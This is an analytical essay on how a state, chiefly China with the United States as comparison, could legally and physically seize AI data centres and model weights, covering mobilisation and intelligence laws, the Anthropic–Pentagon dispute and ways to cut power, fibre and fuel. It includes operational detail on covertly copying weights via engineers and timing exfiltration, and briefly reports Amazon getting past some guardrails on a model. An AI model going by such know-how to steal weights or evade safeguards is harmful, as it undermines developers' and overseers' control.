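# Physical seizure of AI data centres and model weights by a state

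## What a state would seize, and what for

A state seizes an AI developer when it takes physical control of the company's hardware, or of the trained models stored on it, whether or not it becomes the owner. Governments have long held such powers over ships, factories and land. Lawyers distinguish *requisition*, the compulsory temporary use of private property, from *expropriation*, its compulsory and permanent transfer to the state. Either could in principle apply to AI. A few companies train the most capable systems, and armies and intelligence services want them. The government that polices the land where a data centre stands can usually also control the grid that powers it.

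No state is publicly known to have seized a *frontier developer*, a company that trains models whose capabilities are at or near the best available. The evidence on whether a state could do so, and what it would get, therefore comes from partial cases. China is the most important country to examine because its *party-state* (the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) has the strongest coercive hold on its own firms. The United States is the natural comparison because its government came into open conflict with a leading developer in 2026.

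### The parts of a developer

The chips would be the easiest part for a state to find, because each chip is in one place and the state can send people there. *Training* is the long computation that produces a model, and *inference* is running the finished model for its users. Both need specialised AI chips, and training needs a *cluster*, a large number of chips wired together to work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an advanced model as needing tens of thousands of chips, with the power, cooling and networking to match. It also describes chips as, in economists' terms, excludable and rival. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep other people from using it, most crudely by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. They are rival because a chip that is busy with one job cannot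 do another at the same time.

The developer may not own that place. Ben Thompson points out in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud hosting. A state that wanted such a company's computing would have to deal with the cloud providers, which have other customers. Some of the machines may also be in another country. Data centres that a developer owns or rents outside its home state's territory are usually called *offshore compute*. In *distributed training*, a developer trains one model across several sites, so no single building runs the whole job.

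Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that the model has learned. Each number is a *parameter*, and the largest models have trillions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable chips and software. The weights take up much less space than the machinery used to train them. Two trillion parameters at two bytes each come to four terabytes, which fits on a drive that one person can carry. During training, the developer also saves copies of the weights at intervals, called *checkpoints*, so even an unfinished model tends to exist in several versions. A state can seize the disk that holds one copy, but this does not affect the other copies. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall these models once they are published.

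Sastry and colleagues group training data and algorithms with trained models as goods that are easy to share and hard for governments to control. They rate algorithms as the hardest to keep people from using, data and trained models as somewhat easier, and chips as much easier than any of these. Their historical example is the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

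A careful developer stores its weights in scrambled form, so soldiers who seize the disks cannot read them without the *encryption key*, a short string of data that unscrambles them. The developer can keep the key in the same building as the weights, keep it in another country, or divide it among several employees so that none of them can unlock the weights alone.

A state can also find the staff and detain them or turn them back at the border, but it needs their work and judgment, which are harder to seize. Sastry and colleagues mention Google employees whose protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, led the company to withdraw from it. Those employees were opposing their employer in a country with strong civil liberties. An engineer in Hangzhou would have far less room to resist the security services, though even there a reluctant expert can work slowly or give vague answers,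 and an official without the expertise may not notice.

### To stop, to use, or to have alone

A state that "takes over" a developer could have at least three aims, some much harder to achieve than others. Writers on this subject often treat the takeover as a single act.

A state may want only to stop a system, because it thinks the system is dangerous or the company disloyal. Something close to this happened in the United States in June 2026. In a New York Times column excerpted by New Savanna (2026), Ross Douthat recounts that Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release, citing safety, and then released Fable, a version with guardrails. Amazon, an Anthropic investor and customer, found a way past some of the guardrails, and the White House learned of it. Officials there were dissatisfied with Anthropic's response and issued an export-control order that barred foreigners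 in the United States, and everyone abroad, from using Fable. Anthropic treated the order as a requirement to shut the model off. Douthat notes that the details are disputed, but in his account the government did not enter a data centre. A company that obeys the law can stop its own system when it receives an order, so physical force matters here mainly as a way to enforce the order if the company refuses.

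Shutting down a service does not destroy the model's weights, so the developer or anyone else with a copy can start the model again. Sastry and colleagues observe that a single copy can run on relatively little computing power, which makes the machines running it very hard to find. An open-weight model can keep running around the world even after the state closes down the developer.

A state may instead want to use the system, for example for intelligence analysis or cyber operations. It then needs a readable copy of the weights, enough chips to run it on, the software that connects the two, and people who can keep it all working. The developer does not have to lose anything, since it could go on serving its customers from another copy while an army ran its own. A model that leads the field when the state takes it may be ordinary a year later, so a state that wants to stay at the frontier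 also needs the capacity to train successors.

The hardest aim to achieve is *exclusive control*, which means having the weights while nobody else has a usable copy. Seizing weights, unlike seizing a warship, does not in itself deprive the former owner of them. Copies could survive on a backup server, with a foreign subsidiary, or in the hands of an employee or a thief, and it is hard to see how any inspection could prove beyond doubt that none exist. Even if the state succeeded, it would have exclusive control of only one model, and a rival developer may have another that is nearly as good.

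| Part | To stop the system | To use it | To have exclusive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, power, network | Cutting off one of them, at every site where the model runs | A working cluster, though not necessarily the developer's | As for use |
| Weights | Not needed | One complete copy | The only usable copy |
| Encryption keys | Not needed | Needed if the copy is encrypted | Needed, with no outsider able to unlock another copy |
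| Code and data | Not needed | Software for inference; training code and data as well if the state wants a successor | As for use |
| Staff | Not needed | People able to run the system, from the developer or elsewhere | As for use, and nobody leaves with a copy |

### What a party-state can try first

Seizure is a late step. Before it, a party-state can refuse a model the licence it needs for public release, work through party committees inside the company, take a small shareholding that gives it a say in decisions, bar founders and engineers from travelling abroad, and steer scarce computing power towards firms that cooperate.

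All of these leave the company running. Its engineers keep working, its investors keep paying for the electricity, and the state gets what it wants through people who already understand the system. Officials can also tighten or relax the pressure as they learn how the company responds. They give up most of these advantages in a raid, because they must then operate what they have taken with staff whose employer they have just raided. A raid also alerts anyone elsewhere who holds a copy of the weights or a key to hide it, so a second raid would meet better preparation than the first. Beijing's apparent preference for steering companies over seizing them fits this reasoning. A government would probably send in the police only when a company has refused an order, or when officials no longer trust it to carry one out or think they cannot wait.

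### The argument from force

The softer means rest on a claim that the state would win if they failed. The argument is that a firm cannot outlast the police and army of the state it is in, so the state can have the firm's AI whenever it wants it badly enough. Two American essays from March 2026 make this argument forcefully. Both responded to a dispute in which the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with blacklisting and legal compulsion after the company refused to drop its limits on the military use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

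Thompson's essay argues that international law is fake because no body is strong enough to enforce it, so what a state may do ultimately depends on what other states can make it do. He adds that even a few nuclear weapons can deter the strongest power, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If the comparison holds, Thompson argues, a frontier developer is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no government will tolerate such a developer if it insists on its independence. He thinks either Anthropic will accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the President decide how its models are used, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson grants that existing models are nowhere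 near that powerful, so his argument is about where AI is heading.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a state in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because one that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. American law already reflects this, he notes, since a citizen may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. In Smith's view, a company that demands full control over such AI is therefore asking for the equivalent of a private nuclear weapon. If the company built superintelligence first and kept it obedient, its chief executive would in effect rule the world. Smith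 concludes that no type of government will allow that, and he names the Chinese Communist Party among those that would lose their power. He says developers can either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and recommends that they submit.

Both pieces mix description with prescription. Thompson describes a reality when he writes that "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it", and in the next sentence he tells Anthropic to align itself with that reality. The description gives a company a prudent reason to yield, but no reason to think that the government is in the right. Thompson has a further premise that could fill the gap, that Americans elect their President and Congress and do not elect Amodei, but he says that his main argument does not depend on it. Smith's statement that one cannot "reasonably expect" a state to leave frontier AI alone can be read as a forecast or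 as a form of permission. Readers heard both. Gruber (2026) took Thompson's passage as a case against rule by corporations, and reported that the journalist Nilay Patel had called it a case for fascism. The distinction has a practical consequence for China, because the forecast about what people with guns will tolerate applies very well to a one-party state, even though the appeal to elections does not.

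Smith writes that there is "simply no third option", but the state and the company have a good deal of middle ground while AI remains short of a decisive weapon. Smith himself reports that Anthropic had gone back to talks with the military and would probably reach an agreement. Anthropic also announced a legal challenge, in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, and Thompson acknowledged that the Pentagon could replace Claude with another company's model. The middle ground may shrink as the technology improves, but by then the company might also be harder to coerce, and Smith's first option, the attempt to overthrow the state, would no longer be fanciful. A government that believes the argument therefore has some reason to act early, when the evidence will still look thin.

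More important for the question of seizure, the argument supports the claim that a government can overrule a developer or close it, but the balance of force has little bearing on whether the government would then hold a working model, or the only copy of one. The two essays also imply different aims. Smith's monopoly seems to require exclusive or nearly exclusive control, since any other private copy of a decisive weapon would break it. Thompson favours open-source models and thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. He wants the government to have the last word over Anthropic, which it could have even if the weights were widely held.

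Dean Ball, the best-known critic of the Pentagon's conduct and previously the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, does not deny that the state is stronger. But his *Clawed* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), as quoted by Noahpinion, argues that the threat to Anthropic struck at private property, because it signalled to every company that the government would take whatever it needed for national security. Ten days later, on the podcast EconTalk (2026), he described the government's message as a demand to do business on its terms or face destruction, and called this "a kind of usurpation of private property". He believes the state should make broad rules meant to be timeless and universal, and then apply them. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports his position that the Pentagon was entitled to cancel its contract with Anthropic, but not to try to bar other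 companies from dealing with it. *The Situation* (Rozenshtein and Wittes, 2026) likewise treats the dispute as a matter of the rule of law, whatever one thinks of the company.

Ball conceded on EconTalk that there was some truth in the charge that Anthropic was making public policy through a private contract, and that if its limits mattered so much, it should have refused to sell to the military at all until Congress wrote them into law. He disagrees with Thompson about the harm coercion does to the government that uses it. AI development needs enormous amounts of capital, and investors will hesitate if an official can ruin a company over a contract term. He also said that foreign customers are wary of large Chinese technology firms because everyone knows the Chinese government regards them as military assets, and that American firms have benefited from the belief that they are separate from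 Washington.

Ball's argument about what a state ought to do is stronger than Thompson's, and Thompson's essay has no real answer to it beyond elections. It is less convincing as a forecast. It would restrain a government that has a reputation for leaving property alone and wants to keep it, but by Ball's own account the Chinese party-state has already lost much of that reputation. The deterrent he describes is therefore weakest in the country where seizure would be easiest to order.

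## The legal power to take over a developer

China has several laws that officials could use to take over a developer, while the United States has fewer, and none that fits the purpose well. Legislators in both countries wrote mainly about buildings, machines and vehicles, so the laws apply much more clearly to chips than to model weights. How useful a law is to a government in a hurry depends on who can sign the order, what has to happen first, what the state must pay the owner, and whether a judge could step in before the operation is over.

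### Property law and emergencies in China

Article 13 of China's Constitution permits the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest if it follows the law and pays compensation. Chinese courts do not strike down statutes for breaching the Constitution, so an owner has to rely on ordinary legislation. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires fair and reasonable compensation for both expropriation and requisition. Its detailed rules on expropriation concern land and buildings. Its rule on requisition also covers movable property, which would include servers, but only for urgent needs such as disaster relief or epidemic control, and the government must return the property after use and pay for any loss or damage. The Code leaves the protection of data to other laws. An official relying on the Code alone could therefore expropriate the building and, in an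 emergency, requisition the chips temporarily, but would have no clear authority over the weights.

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments from county level upwards requisition equipment, facilities and premises. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public-health emergencies and "social security incidents", meaning threats to public order such as riots and terrorism. In a public-order incident, officials may also take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a given area. Governments must return what they requisition and pay fair compensation.

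An AI system that was disrupting hospitals or power stations would probably count as an emergency of this kind, and a local government could act within hours. The law would be much harder to apply to a model that was merely valuable. The power also ends when the emergency does, so it is more useful to a state for stopping a system than for keeping one.

### The mobilisation law of 2026

The National Defence Mobilisation Law goes further, because its purpose is to put civilian resources to military use. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the parliament's annual sessions, adopted a revised version on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) gives the law's new definition of mobilisation, which includes ensuring "a rapid transition between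 peacetime and wartime".

党建网, a website that the Party's propaganda department supervises, carries the official text of the National Defence Mobilisation Law in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The Standing Committee decides on full or partial mobilisation when there is a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests, and the President then issues the order. If the threat is direct and calls for an immediate response, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces) may take the necessary measures without waiting for the Standing Committee to decide, reporting to it at the same time.

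*China Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026), from the American research group Institute for the Study of War, concludes that the wording about a "direct threat" probably lets Beijing use the law short of war, including to mobilise the civilian AI sector. The conclusion is reasonable, but the fast route is older than the update suggests. The 2010 law already included it and did not require a state of war either, as the English text in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) shows. The revision added "development interests" to the list of triggers, a phrase vague enough that a government could probably stretch it to cover a foreign chip embargo or the impending loss of a leading AI company.

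Article 63 lets governments from county level upwards expropriate or requisition civilian resources once the state has decided to mobilise and its stockpiles cannot meet the need in time, according to *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The stockpile condition would give a frontier developer little protection, since the state is unlikely to have a comparable cluster in reserve. A lawyer might still ask whether a decision by the cabinet and the military commission alone, under the fast route, counts as a decision to mobilise under Article 63. But the fast route covers any necessary measure in the law, which suggests that they could order expropriation too, and a county official seems very unlikely to refuse them on this point.

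The word "expropriate" caused alarm in Taiwan, whose companies have large investments on the mainland. Article 63 provides for both expropriation and requisition, although the Institute for the Study of War wrote that the government could now expropriate property instead of requisitioning it. Article 51 of the National Defence Law, as translated in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), already allowed the state to expropriate or requisition equipment, facilities and premises for mobilisation. The 2026 revision brought the mobilisation law into line with that article.

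The April 2026 draft revision of China's National Defence Mobilisation Law (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026) sets out how a requisition would proceed. The draft did not yet mention expropriation, and the final law numbers its articles differently. Under the draft, the armed forces state what they need, and a government at county level or above requisitions it. That government registers each item and gives the holder a receipt. It may have the property converted for military use, but must restore and return it afterwards. The draft exempts household necessities and the essential property of welfare institutions, but not data centres.

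The draft also defines the civilian resources that the state can requisition as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals "own or use". The state could therefore requisition servers from a developer that rents them or from the cloud company that owns them. Compensation must be fair and reasonable, but it covers direct economic losses, so a company that fell behind its competitors while the army used its cluster would struggle to claim for the lost lead. If a company refuses, the government sets a deadline for compliance, after which it may use force and impose a fine.

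Model weights fit this definition badly, since "materials" in the Chinese text suggests physical goods. Other articles come closer to covering them. Companies with military research or production tasks must keep reserves of technology, data and software as well as equipment. After mobilisation, anyone who supplies them with such things must put their needs first. If an arms manufacturer were building a product on a developer's model, the developer could be obliged to serve the manufacturer ahead of its other customers, without any seizure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* says the technology provisions aim to make civilian technological infrastructure a dependable base for military operations, which is a fair reading. Article 8 refers only to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields", so Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National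 Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells intelligence on Chinese firms, goes too far when it claims that the article explicitly brings AI into the framework.

Under China's revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, governments must survey the country's mobilisation potential in peacetime, and the organisations they survey now have a legal duty to answer truthfully and completely. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview with two scholars in the Chinese military press, the law professor Li Weihai described the survey as the groundwork for knowing what resources the state can call on. Officials could use it to list AI clusters, with their owners and locations, long before they wanted to take one.

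It is less certain that officials could make good use of what they took. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* reports an estimate by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, even though China has roughly 70% of the world's production capacity. An article from a Beijing defence think tank blamed the shortfall mostly on the difficulty of getting civilian firms to support the military. It argued that resources are only potential resources if officials cannot quickly identify, organise and legally allocate them. A frontier AI system is harder to requisition than drones, so the warning applies even more to AI.

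### Secret assistance and police seizure

Chinese security agencies can demand help from organisations without a mobilisation or an emergency. The National Security Law of 2015 obliges citizens and organisations to give the security services, the police and the military the support they need. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires them to cooperate with intelligence work and keep it secret. This duty is to cooperate "according to law", and lawyers disagree about how much that phrase limits it. Intelligence agencies may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings when a task requires it. They must return the property afterwards, pay for its use and compensate for any loss.

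This may be the most useful of these laws for a state that wants a copy of the weights. An agency could ask two or three engineers to copy the files, supply the encryption key and tell nobody. The developer would keep its hardware and go on serving its customers, and its foreign investors might never find out. The request would rely on a broad interpretation of the duty to cooperate, because the law does not list data among the things an agency can requisition. But an engineer who disputed that interpretation would have to raise the objection with the agency that made the request.

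The police can act more openly. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, investigators must seal or seize property and documents that may help to prove a suspect's guilt or innocence. They do not need a judge's warrant, since a senior police officer can authorise the search. Under rules that the highest court, the prosecutors and the police ministry issued in 2016, investigators collecting electronic evidence must seize the original storage device if they can, and otherwise extract the data. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, similarly allows officers to seal or seize premises, facilities and property that they suspect someone has used for espionage, if a security chief at city level or above approves.

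A suspected leak of state secrets at an AI company would be enough to start either kind of investigation. The state does not pay the owner of lawfully seized property while it is held, and investigators have to return only what turns out to be irrelevant. Legally, they hold the property as evidence, so they would have no authority to run the model for the army. But if police copied the disks for the case file, they would have a copy of the weights, and an outsider could not easily check what happened to it.

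### Whether a Chinese court could intervene

An owner can challenge a requisition under the Administrative Litigation Law and dispute the amount of compensation. But filing the case does not normally suspend the order, so the authorities can finish the operation while the case is pending. The same law bars courts from hearing complaints about acts of state in national defence, and the Supreme People's Court counts general mobilisation among these. Criminal seizures are also outside administrative litigation, though an owner can complain about them to the police and then to the prosecutors. Under the April draft of the mobilisation law, if a mobilisation order prevents lawsuits from going ahead normally, the usual rules on suspending deadlines and proceedings would apply, which would preserve the owner's claim but postpone the hearing.

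| Route in China | Who decides | Trigger | What the state owes | What a court could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency requisition | Local government, county level or above | Disaster, accident, epidemic or public-order incident | Return and fair compensation | Review it, usually without suspending it |
| Mobilisation | The Standing Committee, or the cabinet and military commission at once if the threat is direct; local governments do the taking | Threat to security, development interests or the other listed interests, with stockpiles too low | Compensation, and return if the property was only requisitioned | Possibly review the amount of compensation, but not the decision to mobilise |
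| Intelligence assistance | The intelligence agency | An intelligence task | Return, payment for use and compensation for loss | Very little, since the request is secret |
| Criminal or espionage seizure | Police or state security chiefs | Suspected crime or espionage | Return of irrelevant items | Nothing during a criminal investigation; later review of some espionage seizures |

Zhang Han, a spokeswoman for the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office, said in September 2026 that both the decision to mobilise and any expropriation had clear legal conditions and procedures, and that law-abiding investors had no need to worry. She was answering a question about Taiwanese companies, as the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报 reported in *大陆修订国防动员法引台商资产疑问 国台办：会保障合法权益*. Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a security association in Taiwan, told Domino Theory that the law was "a blank check". Yang's description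 is closer to what a developer would face. The law does set conditions, but the bodies that decide whether they are met are the ones that want the property, and Domino Theory notes that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Party.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

The US government threatened to compel a frontier developer in February 2026. On Tuesday the 24th, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until Friday evening to grant the military unrestricted use of Claude, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt the model to the military's needs, or cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk", which would force many Pentagon contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their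 work. Claude was then the only AI model used for the military's most sensitive work, and a defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now".

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the President broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains what Title I, the part with the strongest powers, would allow. The President can move government orders to the front of a company's queue. Agencies do this regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it. The President can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. During the Korean War the government used allocation to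 ration metals such as copper and aluminium. It has rarely used the power since, so courts have said little about its limits.

Rozenshtein separates two demands that the Pentagon might have made. The first is for the existing Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it offered nobody a Claude without those restrictions. He thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government here, though neither side has a sure case. The second demand is for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards from the model itself. That looks much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow the government to demand. By default, a federal regulation lets a company refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate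 the First Amendment if a court regarded training a model as expression, which is unsettled.

An order to hand over the weights would raise the same difficulty as retraining, because Anthropic sells access to Claude and does not supply copies of the weights. The Act fits hardware better. Cloud companies already sell computing time, and the President could plausibly direct them to reserve a cluster for the government. The companies would still own and run the machines, since Title I lets the government direct what a business does with its products and capacity but does not let it take possession of them.

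A company that received an order would have a realistic chance of getting before a judge quickly. Refusing an order is a crime under the Act, so Rozenshtein expects that Anthropic would have complied under protest and asked for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. He adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat alone might change the company's behaviour.

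Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. The government's decision to blacklist Anthropic left the more ambitious reading of the Defense Production Act untested. Doubts about the law may have influenced that decision, but so may the availability of other suppliers. Axios reported that xAI had already agreed to bring its Grok model into classified systems and that talks with Google and OpenAI were speeding up. The designation pushed Claude out of military work, the opposite of a seizure's purpose. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to the supply chain and the other as essential.

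The Act's most recent extension ran to September 2026, and the government could use Title I after that only if Congress renewed it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) had only reached the committee report stage by April, so it does not establish that a renewal followed. Congress has extended the Act many times before, so it could well restore the powers if they lapsed.

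### Youngstown and the limit on seizure

The leading American case on outright seizure also comes from the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents kept running the mills on the government's behalf. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to do this.

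Congress had passed laws that allowed some seizures. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but the government told the Court that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is still in the United States Code. It lets the President take over a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses an order for military articles or materials, and requires the government to pay fair compensation. A government lawyer could try to argue that a data centre is such a facility and that its output counts as articles or materials, but that would be a considerable stretch for a service delivered over a network.

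Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown is the usual guide to such questions. It holds that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided. An order giving the Pentagon priority access to a model would fall into the strongest category while the Defense Production Act was in force. No statute clearly authorises a raid on a data centre to copy the weights, and the company could argue that Congress had deliberately let the power to requisition property lapse. The Fifth Amendment would entitle the owner to just compensation for property the government took for public use, although owners usually have to sue for the money afterwards.

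Youngstown is less reassuring about timing. A federal judge ruled against Truman on 29 April, three weeks after the seizure, but higher courts let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court's decision on 2 June. The owners then got their mills back with the business little changed. A government that seized an AI developer could copy a few terabytes of weights in hours and still have them after returning the company. A court could order the government to delete its copy, but the company would have difficulty confirming the deletion. An injunction would protect a developer well only if a court issued it before the seizure, and a government that expected to lose in court would have a reason not to announce its plans.

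### An order that stopped two models

In June 2026, the US government used a different law against Anthropic, and this time the company complied at once. The export-control order against foreign users of Fable, which Douthat recounts, also covered Mythos, a more powerful related model. Anthropic switched both off for all users, including Americans.

Export controls can reach people inside the United States because American rules have long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's own country. A company that sells a model over the internet does not normally know its users' nationalities, and some of its own engineers are likely to be foreign. If an order nominally applied only to foreigners, the company might therefore have to shut the model down to be sure of complying, at least until it had a system for checking identities.

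The order was a much more effective use of state power than the February ultimatum, because the government only had to forbid something, not prove that Anthropic was obliged to make or sell anything. Judges may also have less scope to intervene. If the order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual statute for export controls, Anthropic could not have used the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, because Congress exempted export decisions from it, though Anthropic could still have raised constitutional objections. But the order gave the government no new access to either model, and the weights stayed with Anthropic. China also has export rules, which matter most when a developer tries to move its models or staff abroad.

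### Restraint in one country and form in the other

American law gives developers limited protection against seizure. It impedes a President who tries to take hardware or weights on his own authority, and makes it risky for the government to go to court to compel retraining. But it does not prevent officials from threatening a company's other business, and it gave Anthropic little protection against an order to stop. The protection also depends on Congress. In Youngstown, the Court objected that Truman had seized the steel mills without legislative authority, but it did not hold that the government could never seize them. After a serious AI incident, Congress might pass a requisition statute within weeks. A developer could still contest the compensation and raise constitutional claims, but it would lose its best argument, that Congress had not authorised the seizure.

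China's leaders face no independent legislature or court. Under the mobilisation law, the coordinating commission works under the centralised leadership of the Party's Central Committee, and Domino Theory describes the National People's Congress as a rubber stamp for the Party's priorities. If the leaders decided to take over a developer, the law would determine which office signed the order, what form the receipt took and how the company applied for compensation. Using these powers would still harm the economy, but weighing that harm would be a political decision for the leaders, not a legal limit enforced by a court.

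The Chinese rules do bind lower-level officials. The April draft provides for punishing officials who requisition property without registering it, refuse to issue a receipt, or fail to return it. The leadership has good reason to enforce such rules, because it would not want a city government or a single security agency to take a national asset for itself. A provincial governor who sent police into a data centre on his own initiative could be breaking the law, though he would probably worry more about having acted without Beijing's permission.

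## Taking control of the site, the power and the network

Once the order is signed, officials have to carry it out at a particular building. An AI data centre needs constant electricity, cooling for its chips, and fibre-optic links to the outside world. Officials could cut any of these from outside, or send people in to take over the running machines.

### Cutting the power, the cooling or the fibre

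A large data centre takes its electricity from a high-voltage grid connection, usually through its own substation. If the grid company opens the switch there, batteries take over within milliseconds. They typically last five to fifteen minutes, and the diesel generators normally need less than a minute to start and take on the load. The model's users notice nothing if all the generators work, but if they fail, the operators have a few minutes to save their work and shut the machines down in an orderly way.

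Some AI sites would stop sooner in a power cut because they have less backup. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid at its new Atlanta site was reliable enough to do without on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips. An outage delays training, but the developer can resume it later, so full backup may not be worth the price.

After a power cut, the finished weights are still on the disks, and a training run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, usually a few minutes to a few hours. Developers plan for interruptions because hardware fails often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, and it still finished the model.

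Chips stop sooner when they lose cooling than when the site loses grid power. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, put the electricity use of a rack of AI servers at 30 to 100 kilowatts, with some racks reaching 250. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Above about 100 kilowatts, air cannot carry the heat away and the rack needs liquid cooling. If the pumps stop, the liquid in the pipes absorbs the heat for perhaps a minute or two, and then the chips slow down and switch themselves off to avoid damage. The pumps are inside the site and usually have backup power, so someone outside could not easily stop them without also cutting the electricity. Cutting the water main takes longer to work, because many liquid-cooled sites circulate the same water in a closed loop, and those that cool by evaporation normally store enough to last for hours.

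Cutting the fibre leaves the chips running. Customers lose the service at once, and engineers elsewhere lose their remote access. But a training run can continue, since the chips communicate over a network inside the building and the training data is usually stored there too. Staff on site can still control the machines.

The fibre matters most to a state that wants to stop the developer from sending the weights away. The two-trillion-parameter model described earlier, at four terabytes, would take a little over five minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, but more than eighteen days over a satellite terminal that uploads 20 megabits per second. Such a state would therefore want to cut the fibre before anyone inside knows that a raid is coming. It would also want to leave the power on, for reasons related to encryption.

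### How long the diesel would last

If the state cuts the grid connection and surrounds the site, the site can run only as long as its generators do. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour. A site that draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, uses 4.8 million kilowatt-hours in 48 hours, so its generators would burn about 1.3 million litres. Delivering that much fuel would take about 43 road tankers carrying 30,000 litres each, or nearly one an hour. A one-gigawatt site would need ten times as much.

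Few operators store more than a day or two of fuel, because they expect to buy more during a long power cut. China's national design code for data centres, GB 50174-2017, sets a standard of 12 hours of fuel for the highest class of site, or less if the operator can rely on outside deliveries. This is sensible protection against a storm or an equipment failure, but a government can stop the tankers at the gate or tell the fuel company not to send them.

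The operator could make the fuel last much longer by switching off most of the chips. At a tenth of the load, two days' fuel would last twenty days. A load of one megawatt, enough for several of the densest racks, could run for 200 days. A blockade would therefore end large-scale training within days, but it might take months to stop a few racks running a finished model, so a state that wanted to stop them sooner would have to send people in.

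### Who holds these inputs in China

A few state companies own China's grid. The National Development and Reform Commission (2021), the central planning agency, addressed a notice on electricity purchasing to three grid companies (State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power) and to the big state-owned electricity generators, such as Huaneng, Datang and China Three Gorges. State Grid covers most of the country, China Southern covers five southern provinces, and Inner Mongolia Power covers western Inner Mongolia, where developers have built several large data-centre hubs.

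Under the same notice, users connected at 10 kilovolts or more, which would include any large data centre, should in principle buy their electricity on the market, directly from a generator or from a retailer. A data centre therefore has some choice of supplier, but its electricity still arrives over the grid company's lines. Changing supplier would not help a developer that the grid company had disconnected.

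Three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run the national fibre networks and the main links abroad. A private developer can rent capacity from two of them in case one fails, but would still depend on the state. The Party appoints the heads of the carriers and of the central grid companies, so the executives who received an instruction from Beijing would depend on the Party for their careers. Officials would not need to pass a law or win a court case first.

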